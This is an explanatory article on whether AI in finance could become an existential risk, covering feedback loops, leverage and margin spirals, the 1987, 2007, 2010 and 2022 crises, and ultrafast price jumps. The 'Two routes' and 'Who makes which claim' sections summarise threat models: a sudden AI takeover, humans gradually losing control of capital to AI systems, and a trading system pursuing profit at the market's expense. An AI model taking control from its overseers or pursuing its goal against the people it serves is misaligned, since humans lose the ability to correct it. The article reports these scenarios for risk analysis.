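# Finance and AI as a risk to humanity's long-run future

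## What the argument claims

Banks and investment funds use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to trade, assess borrowers and manage their cash, while investors and lenders pay for new AI models and the data centres that run them. Some economists and regulators fear that finance and AI could amplify each other's effects, so that a small disturbance grows into a very large one. A few writers on AI go further and argue that humanity could permanently lose its future, or its say over that future.

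Joined together, these worries form a chain of four steps:

1. AI systems take over financial decisions that people used to make.
2. The reactions of these systems feed on one another. One system's sale moves the price, and the new price sets off the next sale.
3. The loop outruns its brakes, meaning the exchanges, regulators and central banks that would normally halt it.
4. The damage lasts, and humanity never recovers what it lost.

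Evidence for one step does not establish the next. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, ask for a separate argument for every step between an AI failure and a permanent catastrophe, and they note that a financial collapse does not by itself imply that all humans disappear. As a hypothetical example, if each of the four steps had a one in two chance of happening given the earlier ones, the chance of all four happening would be one in sixteen.

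### Markets, banks and borrowed money

Hall (2024), a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, says in the speech *Monsters in the deep?* that financial markets serve two purposes. They let people pass risks to one another, because somebody is usually ready to buy or sell. They also produce prices, which help firms and households judge what things are worth. When prices are badly wrong, even people who have never traded a share can make bad decisions.

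A bank takes deposits that customers can withdraw at short notice and lends the money out for years. This works as long as they do not all withdraw at once. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025) describes how a run starts when something makes depositors doubt the bank. They move their money to a place they think is safe, and the bank cannot turn its loans into cash fast enough to pay them. A run on one bank soon spreads to others.

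Leverage is assets divided by the owner's capital, with lenders supplying the rest. A hypothetical fund with $10 million of its own money and $90 million of borrowed money holds $100 million of assets, so its leverage is 10. If the assets lose 5% of their value, the fund loses $5 million, which is half of its capital, and its leverage rises to 19. Its lenders may then force it to sell assets.

Systemic risk is the risk that trouble in one part of the financial system spreads until the system stops serving the economy. Cecchetti and colleagues trace it to five sources, all of which existed long before AI. These are leverage, the mismatch between deposits that can be withdrawn quickly and loans that are repaid slowly, the exposure of many firms to the same danger, debts between firms, and reliance on services that few others can supply.

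### What an AI agent adds

In algorithmic trading, which has existed for decades, a program decides what to buy or sell, when, and how much. Traditional programs follow fixed instructions, so the same input always produces the same order. Cecchetti and colleagues see two differences in newer AI. It can give different answers to the same question, and firms can let it make judgement calls with little or no supervision.

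An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and can act, for example by trading or paying. Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides from the London School of Economics, attributes an agent's autonomy to the whole deployed system, which includes the model and the tools, data and permissions that its owner has connected to it. Even a brilliant model is not an agent if a bank uses it only to answer questions, but the bank would have an agent if it gave that model access to its trading account.

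Hall's speech is about what he calls deep trading agents, which would be neural networks (programs that learn patterns from large amounts of data) that choose trading strategies as well as carry them out. He imagined one that looks for assets priced below their worth and another that predicts what other traders are about to do. He said he had not seen such agents in the market. A Dutch regulator had found that trading firms widely used machine learning, but mostly simple statistical methods applied to data such as recent price trends. As Hall understood it, firms used deep learning to search for trading signals and then built the signals into more predictable programs.

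That was in 2024, and this has probably changed since. Danielsson now counts treasury departments, which manage banks' cash, among the largest users of AI within banks. But a department can use AI without letting it make the decisions, so the first step of the chain is partly an observation and partly a forecast.

The forecast rests mainly on competition. Early in his career, Hall raced other traders to react to American employment figures, and he says no sensible person now expects to make steady profits that way. Capital moved to faster trading programs because they performed better, which gave them more capital to trade with, and human traders left without anyone ordering them to. Hall expects the same process wherever an AI system outperforms people.

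### How much a loop enlarges a shock

That movement of capital is a feedback loop, a chain of effects that returns to its starting point. A positive loop enlarges the initial change, and a negative loop shrinks it. Hall similarly says that a stable system absorbs a shock while an unstable one amplifies it. Loops are easier to compare if each is given a number.

Call that number the loop gain, g: the size of the change after one trip round the loop, as a fraction of the change that started it. If g stays the same on every trip, the second trip produces g × g, the third g × g × g, and so on. Adding everything up gives

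total effect = first shock × (1 + g + g² + g³ + …) = first shock / (1 − g)

Suppose, as an illustration, that bad news knocks 1% off a price. With g = 0.5, the fall sets off selling that takes off another 0.5%, then 0.25%, then 0.125%, and the total approaches 2%, twice the shock. With g = 0.9 the later falls are 0.9%, 0.81%, 0.73% and so on. They shrink so slowly that the total comes to 10%, ten times the shock. (Adding percentages like this is a simplification, but it does no harm at this scale.)

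The total is very sensitive to g when g is close to 1. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.55 lifts the total from 2 to about 2.2 times the shock, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total from 10 to 20 times the shock. A modest change in how traders react might therefore go unnoticed in a calm market but do great damage in a fragile one. This matches Danielsson's view that the state of the system matters more than the size of the shock.

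AI could be dangerous without creating a new kind of feedback loop. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023) argues that AI reinforces the many destabilising feedback mechanisms already in finance because it is so good at finding the best strategy for whoever uses it. In the formula, this would raise g, which is already positive. AI could also lower g. Danielsson points out that an AI system that judges a shock to be mild will hold its assets or buy more, which steadies the market. With g = −0.5, the total effect is only two-thirds of the first shock.

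The formula fails when g is 1 or more. At g = 1, each trip around the loop adds as much as the one before, so the sum grows without limit and the formula divides by zero. Above 1, the formula gives meaningless results, such as a total of minus two times the shock when g = 1.5. A loop with a gain of 1 or more is a runaway, meaning the effect of the shock keeps growing until some limit or outside action stops it.

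Real loops always reach such a limit, because g does not stay fixed. In a crash, forced sellers eventually have nothing left to sell, or the price drops so far that patient buyers step in. In a boom, buyers run out or lenders refuse to lend more. Funds also run out of money and close. A financial runaway can still ruin a great many people before it ends.

The formula gives the size of the total fall but not its speed, which matters for the third step of the chain. If g is again 0.9, a 1% shock hits on Monday, and each trip round the loop takes a day, the total fall is about 4.1% by Friday. A central bank that acts over the weekend can then prevent more than half of the eventual 10%. With the same gain but one minute per trip, the fall reaches 9.98% within about an hour, before most officials can meet. These numbers are invented too, but Danielsson does expect AI to compress crises from days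 or weeks to minutes or hours, while the official response is built for human speed. He adds that an AI system that predicts no timely help has more reason to sell at once, in which case speed would also raise the gain.

Cecchetti and colleagues report that the sudden crashes caused by high-speed trading have so far had limited effects, with prices soon returning to their earlier levels and few institutions affected. They worry that AI could bring the same speed to parts of finance that have reacted slowly until now.

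### What would make the damage existential

A small shock made ten times larger is still far from ending humanity. The usual definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013): a risk of the early extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or of a permanent and drastic loss of its potential for a good future. Bostrom sorts risks by how many people they affect, including future generations, and by how badly. He classes a recession in one country as local and endurable, whereas an existential risk has to be crushing for nearly all future generations.

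Extinction is only one of Nick Bostrom's four classes of existential risk. In "permanent stagnation" people survive but never reach the level of technology they could have, for example because civilisation collapses and does not recover. In "flawed realisation" they reach it, but in a dismal and irreparable way, and in "subsequent ruination" they reach it in good shape but later ruin their prospects. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential risk more briefly as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse or an unrecoverable dystopia. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *what is existential security*, quotes this definition from his book *The Precipice*.

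Ord also uses the broader idea of a risk factor, which is anything that raises existential risk, even if only by making other catastrophes more likely. His main example is war between great powers, and he also lists global economic stagnation. A financial crisis could be a risk factor even if every bank eventually reopened.

People follow such a long chain of reasoning because the stakes are so high. Bostrom estimates that the Earth alone could support at least 10¹⁶ (ten thousand trillion) future lives. Cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth at least 100 million lives. Readers who accept that arithmetic have a reason to examine unlikely chains, but it doesn't make the individual steps more plausible.

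### Two routes

The crisis route follows all four steps listed above. A loop among AI systems wrecks the financial system, the damage spreads to governments and supplies, and recovery fails. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, offers the closest general model. She contrasts "decisive" risk, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent machine, with "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller AI-related disruptions weaken markets, democratic institutions and trust. A modest event can then trigger failures that spread from one weakened system to the next until civilisation collapses permanently. On this account, finance is one of several weakened systems, so no single crash has to cause the collapse alone.

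*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents a more economic version of the argument, which it calls a runaway scenario. In this scenario, harm from unverified AI work grows faster than productivity, but the economy looks prosperous until something happens that the systems were not ready for and the hidden losses appear. The paper's examples of small precursors are the 2010 "flash crash", in which buyers vanished from American share markets within minutes, the 2021 failure of a home-buying business that relied on an algorithm to price houses, and the Texas power failure of the same year. These examples give little support to the last step, because all three were local and the Texas case depended on the design of an energy market rather than on AI.

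The gradual route needs no crisis. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies have served human needs largely because they could not run without human workers and customers. That dependence fades if AI systems do most of the work and also decide where to invest. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that do not. People might stay rich for a long time while gradually losing control of capital. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes the extreme outcome of this route, a machine economy that can sustain and expand itself, in which most people have nothing left to trade for humanity's survival.

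Trading halts and emergency loans would not help here, since nothing has crashed. The safeguards on this route are laws, ownership rights and the ability to reverse a decision. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore describe it as a separate sequence in which authority passes to AI systems, people lose meaningful influence, and then they lose every realistic means of regaining it. Delegation alone does not complete that sequence. A pension fund that lets an AI system pick its shares can still stop using it, so the argument has to explain why nearly everyone would one day lose that option. If they did, the result would look more like Bostrom's flawed realisation than a collapse, though Kulveit and colleagues think extinction could plausibly follow.

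### Who makes which claim

Central banks and financial regulators make claims about financial stability. Hall borrows a story from AI safety, in which a machine turns the universe into paperclips because its owner told it to make as many as possible, to explain how a trading system could pursue profit at the market's expense. His warning concerns only the stability of markets, and he presents it as his own rather than the Bank of England's. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* also draws on AI safety research and considers only the financial system. Danielsson classes a runaway algorithm, taken alone, as a non-systemic problem, along with fraud and trading outages.

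The claims about humanity's future come from writers on AI risk, such as Kasirzadeh, and Kulveit and colleagues, who rarely focus on finance. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) draws a comparison with the 2008 financial crisis, in which many banks made choices that were individually reasonable but together threatened the whole financial system. It suggests that many AI systems might do the same to a society even if each worked as intended. This analogy leaves open whether trouble in finance could itself cause a catastrophe for humanity.

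The two groups come closest in the report by Cecchetti and colleagues, written for the scientific advisers of the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the stability of the EU's financial system. Cecchetti and colleagues list AI features that could add to systemic risk. The last two, which they call only "potential", are loss of human control over AI and reliance on AI so complete that people can no longer do the tasks themselves. They accept that such reliance could have long-lasting consequences for society even if the AI behaved ethically, then return to what it would mean for banks.

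## How borrowing turns a fall in prices into forced selling

The most thoroughly studied feedback loop in finance comes from borrowing and doesn't require AI. When an asset's price falls, a fund that bought it with borrowed money becomes more leveraged, and its lenders may force it to sell. If the sale pushes the price down further, the fund and every other borrower who owns the asset lose more money. Economists call it a fire sale when forced sellers accept less than an unhurried seller would get.

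### One fund, with invented numbers

Suppose a fund has assets of 100, capital of 10 and a lender that caps its leverage at 10. If the price of the assets falls by 1%, the assets are worth 99, the capital is 9, and leverage rises to 11. At a leverage of 10, capital of 9 can support assets of only 90, so the fund has to sell assets worth 9 to repay debt. A loss of 1 has led to sales of 9. In general, the fund must sell its loss multiplied by (leverage − 1).

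How much damage those sales do depends on liquidity, meaning how easily the fund can sell without moving the price. Suppose that sales of S lower the price by S/2000, so that it takes sales of 20 to move the price by 1%. Sales of 9 then lower it by 0.45%, and the loop gain is

g = (leverage − 1) × assets / 2000 = 9 × 100 / 2000 = 0.45

With the loop-gain formula, the 1% shock leads to a total fall of 1% / (1 − 0.45), or about 1.8%. This is slightly too high, because the fund owns less on each trip round the loop. A step-by-step calculation gives about 1.75%. If the market could absorb twice as much selling, g would halve and the total fall would be 1.3%.

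If the fund instead has a leverage of 20, with the same assets of 100 but capital of only 5, the gain becomes 19 × 100 / 2000 = 0.95, and the formula gives a total fall of 20%. A single fund could never produce that, since selling everything it owns would lower the price by only 5%. It would also go bankrupt long before the price had fallen by 20%, because a 5% loss on the original portfolio wipes out its capital. The fund would then default, and its lenders would seize and sell the remaining assets and bear any shortfall. The fund avoids bankruptcy only if it finds buyers immediately each time it has to sell. Its holdings then shrink so quickly that the fall ends at about 3.6%, and the fund keeps a little under half of its capital.

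### Why lenders tighten at the worst moment

Whether borrowers have to sell depends largely on whether lenders will wait for prices to recover. *Credit Cycles* (Kiyotaki and Moore, 1997) explains why lenders often don't. In its model, farmers borrow to buy land, and nobody can force them to work. Lenders who relied on a farmer's promise might not be repaid, so they lend only as much as the land will be worth when the loan falls due. Farmers therefore need land to borrow as well as to grow crops, and its price limits how much they can borrow.

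If a bad year leaves indebted farmers poorer, they buy less land, its price falls, and the fall makes them poorer still. This effect is fairly weak within a single year. But farmers with less land also earn less the next year, so they buy less then too, and this continues for many years. Buyers foresee this, so today's price falls further to reflect all the weak years ahead. Kiyotaki and Moore calculate that the effect of those later years on today's price is larger than the single-year effect by a factor of one divided by the real interest rate, or fifty times at a rate of 2% per period.

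In the model, the amplification happens even though nobody panics and everyone forecasts prices perfectly after the initial surprise, so better forecasting would not remove it. The model implies that when collateral limits borrowing, each land price depends on the prices in the two preceding periods. *Collateral Constraints and Land Price Dynamics* (Kunieda and Kuwahara, 2026) found this pattern in land prices from Tokyo, Osaka and Hyogo. The finding is consistent with the theory, though other causes could produce the same pattern.

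Kiyotaki and Moore's lenders follow a fixed rule, but Brunnermeier and Pedersen's *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity* lets lenders change the rule while prices are falling. It focuses on the margin, the part of a purchase that a trader must pay for with his own capital. A margin of 10% allows leverage of 10. Lenders set the margin high enough that a price fall would exceed it only rarely, say 1% of the time.

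How lenders respond to a fall in prices depends on what they know. A lender who knows an asset's true value can tell when its price has dropped only because some sellers are in a hurry. He expects the price to recover, so he can safely ask for a smaller margin, which steadies the market. A lender who sees only prices can't tell whether a sharp fall comes from hurried sellers or bad news. It looks to him like greater risk, so he raises the margin. Brunnermeier and Pedersen think real lenders are closer to the second kind, because they set margins mainly by looking at recent price movements.

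Suppose the lender to the invented fund with a leverage of 10 responds to the 1% fall by raising the margin from 10% to 12%. The fund's capital of 9 now supports assets of only 75, so it must sell 24 instead of 9. Those sales lower the price by 1.2%, more than the original shock. The gain is now above 1, and the price falls keep growing as long as lenders keep raising margins like this. If lenders stop at 12%, the next round of sales is only 6.6 and the falls get smaller.

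Brunnermeier and Pedersen call these two mechanisms the loss spiral and the margin spiral, and show that together they do more damage than the sum of their separate effects. Their equation expands into the same kind of series as the loop-gain formula, with one term for each trip round the loop. Prices can also jump suddenly. In their numerical example, when traders have capital of 900, the price of an asset with a true value of 120 can settle at either 120 or about 94. If the traders lose 150 of that capital, the higher price is no longer possible, and at some point as their capital falls, a tiny extra loss makes the price drop abruptly.

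*Liquidity and Leverage* (Adrian and Shin, 2007) suggests that some real institutions behave like the fund in the example. Households mostly do nothing when house prices rise, so their leverage falls, but American commercial banks appeared to aim for roughly constant leverage, as the fund does. At five large Wall Street investment banks, leverage rose as they expanded and fell as they shrank. Such a bank, starting at a leverage of 10, has to sell more than nine times its loss. After a gain, banks buy instead. If a bank keeps its leverage at 10 and its securities gain 1, it borrows and buys another 9, which can push prices higher and leave it with more to sell later. One of the five, Lehman Brothers, had a leverage of around 25 in November 2005, so a 4% fall in its assets would have been enough to wipe out its shareholders.

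Adrian and Shin trace this behaviour partly to value-at-risk, the loss that a firm expects to exceed only with some small probability. Banks hold capital in proportion to it. In a calm market value-at-risk is low, so the same capital supports more borrowing, but in a crisis it jumps and the bank has to shrink its balance sheet. In *Procyclical Leverage and Value-at-Risk* (2013), they again found that leverage falls when value-at-risk rises.

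Adrian, Boyarchenko and Shin (2019), in *On the Scale of Financial Intermediaries*, confirm this finding for leverage calculated from accounting values, but find that leverage calculated from share prices mostly follows how highly investors value the banks. They also find that banks and securities dealers have grown more slowly since the 2008 crisis. Firms also sometimes can't sell. In 2007 many banks had promised emergency credit to investment vehicles set up outside their own accounts. When the vehicles drew on that credit, the banks could not shrink, so they cut lending to one another.

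### Three times when rules did the selling

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell by 22.6%, its largest one-day fall. People usually blame portfolio insurance, a strategy popular with pension funds and other large investors. They used a formula to sell more share futures (contracts to trade shares later at a price fixed now) the further the market fell. This was supposed to limit their losses, and it would have worked well for one investor in a market full of buyers. But many investors followed similar formulas, so even without borrowed money, each round of selling lowered the price that the formulas used for the next round.

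Borrowing played a part through the firms that bought what others were selling. These firms, called specialists, were responsible for keeping trading orderly on the New York Stock Exchange, and they bought shares all day. By the close, thirteen specialist units had no buying power left, according to an official report that Brunnermeier and Pedersen quote. Meanwhile, lenders were asking for more protection. One New York bank raised its margin for certain borrowers from 20% to 25%, and the margin on a share futures contract rose from $5,000 to $15,000 during the month. Brunnermeier and Pedersen offer this as an addition to the portfolio insurance explanation, not a replacement for it.

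In August 2007 the victims were quantitative hedge funds, which use statistical models to choose shares. Many of them bought shares their models favoured and bet against an equal value of others, so that a general rise or fall in the market would hardly affect them. On Tuesday 7 and Wednesday 8 August these funds lost heavily even though the market barely moved. They lost more on Thursday, then regained much of what they had lost on Friday. The press later reported that some of the industry's most successful funds had lost between 5% and 30% so far that month.

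Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, had no access to the funds' records, so they simulated a simple strategy of buying the previous day's worst-performing shares and betting against the best. It lost money in the same week as the funds. They think somebody sold one or more large portfolios in a hurry, probably to cover losses on loans or to cut risk, which moved prices against every fund with similar holdings. Those funds then reached their own loss limits and sold as well, so many missed part of Friday's recovery. Competition had also made such strategies less profitable over the years, and Khandani and Lo think funds had borrowed more to keep up their returns.

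If Khandani and Lo are right, the models did not malfunction. The quick rebound supports them, since bad news about the companies would have kept prices down. *When Everyone Runs for the Exit* (2009) gives a similar account, comparing the returns of a similar strategy that August with the path of prices in a model where everyone sells at once. Still, Khandani and Lo call their account tentative and their evidence indirect. In their 2011 follow-up, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, simulations pointed to an earlier start, with a 45-minute burst of selling on 1 August and a longer one on the morning of 6 August. They also concluded that some traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell withdrew their capital starting on 8 August.

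The British case of September 2022 involved pension schemes, which were among the country's most cautious investors. Pension schemes owe payments decades ahead, and the present cost of those payments rises when interest rates fall. To protect themselves, many schemes had bought government bonds, known as gilts, through funds that borrowed against their gilts to buy more. On 23 September the government announced large tax cuts funded by borrowing. Within days the yield on thirty-year gilts rose by more than one percentage point, and their prices fell sharply.

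A thirty-year bond that pays 4% loses about 15% of its value when yields rise from 4% to 5%. For example, a fund with gilts worth 100 and a leverage of 4 has capital of 25. After a 15% fall, its gilts are worth 85, its capital is 10 and its leverage is 8.5. To return to a leverage of 4, it must sell gilts worth 45 or obtain about 11 in new capital from the pension schemes. Many schemes had the money but could not move it quickly enough, so funds sold gilts into a falling market until the Bank of England began buying them on 28 September. Higher yields had also reduced the present cost of the pensions, so many of these schemes were becoming healthier on paper while their funds were running out of cash.

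### Hedge-fund borrowing in 2026

Hedge funds have since become important buyers of British government bonds, known as gilts. City AM's *Bank of England sounds alarm on leveraged hedge fund bond bets* reports that they had borrowed about £100 billion against gilts in November 2025, and that total borrowing against gilts was the highest since the Bank of England began monitoring it in 2017. The Bank warned that forced sales could start "a feedback loop of further forced selling", especially if lenders refused to renew their loans. It was considering limits on the size of these bets. The Bank of Canada's *Overall assessment* (2026) also finds that hedge funds have bought a growing amount of government debt worldwide.

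The US Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) described several years of rising hedge-fund leverage in government bonds, interest-rate contracts and shares. In November 2026, the Fed found that leverage, particularly at the largest hedge funds, was still at its highest level since it began collecting the data in 2013, as Schroeder (2026) reports in *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system*.

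This high leverage is worrying, but it does not show that the funds are about to sell. The series starts in 2013, so it doesn't cover the years before the 2008 crisis. The loop gain also depends on how much selling the market can absorb and on how lenders set margins. The figures arrive late, too. In the Federal Reserve's *Leverage in the Financial Sector*, most series run to the end of 2025, but those for hedge funds stop three months earlier. A loop lasting a few days could begin and end before any of it appeared in the data.

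### What AI could change

Even if people did all the trading by hand, leverage would work the same way, lenders could still ask for more cash, and large sales would still lower prices. AI can affect the loop's gain and how long each round takes. Cook (2025), in *A Policymaker's View Of Financial Stability*, a speech she gave as a Federal Reserve governor, says that generative AI in trading could make the financial system either more or less stable. The older models help explain why both are possible.

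AI could make forced selling worse by leading funds to borrow more. If a fund's borrowing limit depends on value-at-risk, an AI system that predicts ordinary price movements more accurately may produce a lower risk estimate, which allows the fund to borrow more. If something then happens that the system has not learned to predict, the fund will have more to sell. Competition could also increase borrowing, because if many funds use AI to find the same small profits, those profits will shrink. Managers may then borrow more to make up for it, as Khandani and Lo believe they did before 2007.

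Lenders could use AI too, and it might help. In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model, lenders stabilise the market when they can tell a temporary shortage of buyers from a real loss of value. An AI system that made this distinction reliably would give lenders a reason to leave margins alone during a fire sale. A system that only estimated risk from the latest prices would react as lenders already do, but sooner. It could raise margins every few minutes, while the funds' own systems sold just as quickly to meet them. In 2022, pension schemes needed days to find cash, and a faster cycle of margin calls and sales would have left them even less time.

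These conclusions come from models of human traders, not from observations of AI, but they cast doubt on the hope that a sufficiently clever fund could avoid trouble. Long-Term Capital Management, an American hedge fund, had estimated in advance that lenders in a crisis could raise margins on the safest commercial mortgage securities from 2% to 10%, which would cut the maximum leverage on them from 50 to 10. It therefore negotiated loans whose margins would stay fixed for several weeks. Other funds with similar strategies had no such protection, and Brunnermeier and Pedersen describe how these funds' margins rose as the spiral escalated. Long-Term Capital Management eventually could not fund its positions, and fourteen banks took it over in September 1998.

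## How trading algorithms set each other off

Trading programs can go through a loop of selling in minutes, whereas Long-Term Capital Management had weeks to look for a way out. The loop does not require borrowed money, because each program reacts to prices and volumes that the others have just changed. The best-documented case is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour.

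### Thirty-six minutes in May 2010

On Thursday, May 6, 2010, investors were already nervous about government debt in Europe, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. It was selling the contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. This account comes mainly from *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the CFTC and SEC, the two American regulators that investigated the crash. The report does not name the seller, but CNNMoney (2010) noted that it was widely reported to be Waddell & Reed, a Kansas firm.

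The company used a program that set its sales at 9% of the whole market's trading volume in the previous minute, regardless of price or how long the sale had been going on. In an earlier large sale, the company had combined manual trading with programs that did take price and time into account, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours. This time the program sold about 35,000 in the first thirteen minutes.

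Heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers, so tying sales to volume looks prudent. But much of the trading that afternoon was between high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell many times a second and seldom hold anything for long. They bought contracts from the fund company and soon sold them again, often to one another, and each trade counted as volume. Kyle (2014), in the slides *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, points out that this "hot potato" trading sped up the sell program.

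Suppose each contract the program sells changes hands five times before it reaches someone who keeps it. That adds five to the volume, and a minute later the program sells 9% of five, or 0.45 of a contract, so the loop gain is 0.45. If each contract changed hands about eleven times, the gain would reach 1, and the program would keep speeding up until it had sold its whole order.

Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, spread the fall from futures to shares by buying the cheap futures and selling shares or index funds. The main share indices, already lower on the day, dropped another 5–6% in a few minutes.

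By 2:45:28, buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 E-mini contracts, less than 1% of the amount at the start of the day. The Chicago exchange's computers then automatically paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter or cancel orders, but not complete trades. When the market reopened, prices steadied and soon began to rise.

Some individual shares kept falling. Many small investors had placed stop-loss orders, which tell a broker to sell once a price drops to a chosen level, and these orders reached a market with hardly any buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. The exchanges later cancelled those trades. By 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back to its earlier level. At the worst point the Dow Jones index had been down almost 1,000 points, and about $1 trillion of market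 value had briefly disappeared.

### What the fast traders did

In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied the E-mini trades of more than 15,000 accounts on the day of the crash and the three days before it. They picked out accounts that bought and sold all day without building up large positions, and labelled the sixteen busiest "High Frequency Traders". These sixteen accounted for about 34% of trading volume on the three earlier days and 29% on the day of the crash.

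Yet these traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts combined. Even with the slower traders who played a similar role, the total stayed below 6,000, while the fund company wanted to sell 75,000. The fast traders could trade the contracts among themselves but could not absorb that many. Shortly before the pause, they rapidly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price dropped further.

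Kirilenko and colleagues compared fast traders' holdings with prices second by second, and found the same relationship during the 2010 Flash Crash as on the three days before it. On ordinary days these traders tend to buy just before the price rises, because they react to new information slightly sooner than everyone else. In a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that the fast traders had not caused the crash but had contributed to it by trading ahead of others. As with the quantitative funds in August 2007, trading rules that had done little harm the day before helped push prices down without any malfunction.

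The sell program's share of the blame is less certain. Nanex, a market data company, argues that the program only placed orders that waited for a buyer and never sold to buyers already in the queue. Another study, which Kirilenko and colleagues cite, found that about half of the program's orders were the more aggressive kind, which sell to buyers already in the queue. Bart Chilton, then a commissioner at the CFTC, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit". *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance* recounts that the official report on a sudden swing in US government bond prices on 15 October 2014 also found no clear, single cause, even with data on individual participants.

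### When one program fails alone

The cause was much easier to find when Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012. A technician installing new software had missed one of Knight's eight servers. An old, disused function on that server became active again and kept sending orders after customers had already received the shares they wanted. In about 45 minutes, Knight made some four million trades in 154 stocks while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Investors rescued the firm within days, and a competitor took it over the following year.

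Knight lost money because a faulty server repeated the same mistake until someone stopped it. Its program moved the prices of some shares, but the losses did not depend on other programs reacting to it. Danielsson does not count this kind of isolated failure as systemic. The flash crash had no broken server to switch off. Turning off the sell program might have helped, but the arbitrageurs, fast traders and stop-loss orders would still have been reacting to one another.

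### Price jumps faster than human reactions

Much smaller crashes are common. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), Johnson, Zhao and colleagues searched American share prices from 2006 to 2011 for jumps that lasted less than 1.5 seconds. They counted a jump when a price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8% in total. They found 18,520 jumps, an average of at least twelve per trading day, and the ten companies whose shares jumped most often were all financial institutions.

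Johnson and colleagues take about 650 milliseconds, the time a chess grandmaster needs to notice that her king is in checkmate, as a rough limit on how fast an attentive trader could react. Price jumps lasting longer than a second followed a power law, meaning that large jumps were rarer than small ones by a steady ratio, but the pattern broke down when they included shorter jumps. They interpret this as a change from a market of people and machines to one of machines alone, and they kept that interpretation in the published version, *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013).

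They attribute the jumps to crowding, where many programs use the same strategy. A program that has to react within milliseconds can use only a little past information, which limits the number of possible strategies. In their model, a program that uses only the last three price movements has 16 strategies to choose from. If 100 programs are trading, an average of about six share each strategy, and those six buy or sell at the same moment. The model produces sudden jumps without any outside news, but this doesn't prove that real jumps happen the same way.

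Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, offer a simpler explanation that links the jumps to thin trading. They applied the same definition to 100 heavily traded American shares and counted 526 jumps in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. Of the 2021 jumps, 444 were in American Airlines shares on a single day, during a wave of buying that caught out investors who had bet on falling prices. In both years, the gap between the best offers to buy and to sell usually widened before a jump, and the largest price changes tended to come with little trading.

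This suggests that a jump often starts when traders cancel their waiting orders and leave a gap in the prices on offer. A single ordinary order, which a person could place, can then move the price a long way without any other program reacting to it. An earlier study of 2007 and 2008 had found that one large order triggered 60% of the jumps. If so, most of these events are poor evidence of machines setting each other off, even though they are too fast for people to interrupt. Henrichs and colleagues do not rule out other causes, and say that settling the matter would take fuller records of waiting orders.

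### How many price changes are reactions

Physicists have also tried to measure how much a market reacts to itself in normal times. They use the Hawkes model, which seismologists apply to earthquakes and their aftershocks. In a market, the events are usually changes in the mid-price, halfway between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell. The model gives the rate of events at any moment as

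rate = μ + the sum of φ(time since each past event)

where μ is the rate of events caused by outside news and φ is the extra activity that a past event still adds, which fades with time. Adding up everything that φ contributes over time gives n, the average number of further events that each event directly triggers. Those events trigger others in turn, so the sum is the same as in the loop-gain formula, and one outside event leads on average to 1 / (1 − n) events in all. With n = 0.75, each piece of news leads to four price changes on average, and three of the four are reactions. In general, n is also the share of all price changes that are reactions.

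*The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics & Finance* (Bouchaud, 2024) compares chains of trades that trigger further trades to avalanches in a sand pile, where each rolling grain can dislodge others. When n, the average number of grains that each one dislodges, is just below 1, most avalanches are small but a few are enormous, so a market can look stable for a long time and then move violently for no obvious reason. When n is exactly 1, the average avalanche size is infinite, although every avalanche still ends. In the mathematics, an avalanche can go on forever only when n is above 1.

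But in these studies n treats all price changes alike, whatever their size or direction, so it is not the loop gain of a crash. A small rise followed by a small fall counts as two events, even if the price ends where it began. A high n means that many price changes are reactions to earlier ones, and those reactions may steady the price or push it further.

Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, estimated n from about 24 million changes in the E-mini's mid-price between 1998 and 2010. Their estimate was about 0.3 until mid-2000, rose to 0.6 by 2002, and settled between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007. These figures imply that the average number of price changes per outside event rose from about 1.4 to between 3.3 and 5. They believe the main reason for the increase was high-frequency trading, which grew enormously over the same years.

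They also compared the flash crash with 27 April 2010, when prices fell sharply after a rating agency downgraded Greek government debt. That day n stayed at its usual level, as expected when outside news causes the fall. During the flash crash n rose from an average of 0.72 to 0.95, a level that implies twenty price changes per outside event. It had already reached an unusual level at 2:30, two minutes before the large sale began.

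Filimonov and Sornette hope to use n to warn of future crashes, but two days are very little evidence. They called a reading unusual if it was above the 95th percentile, which by definition happens one time in twenty. A regulator who checked every five minutes would therefore get about four false alarms on an ordinary trading day.

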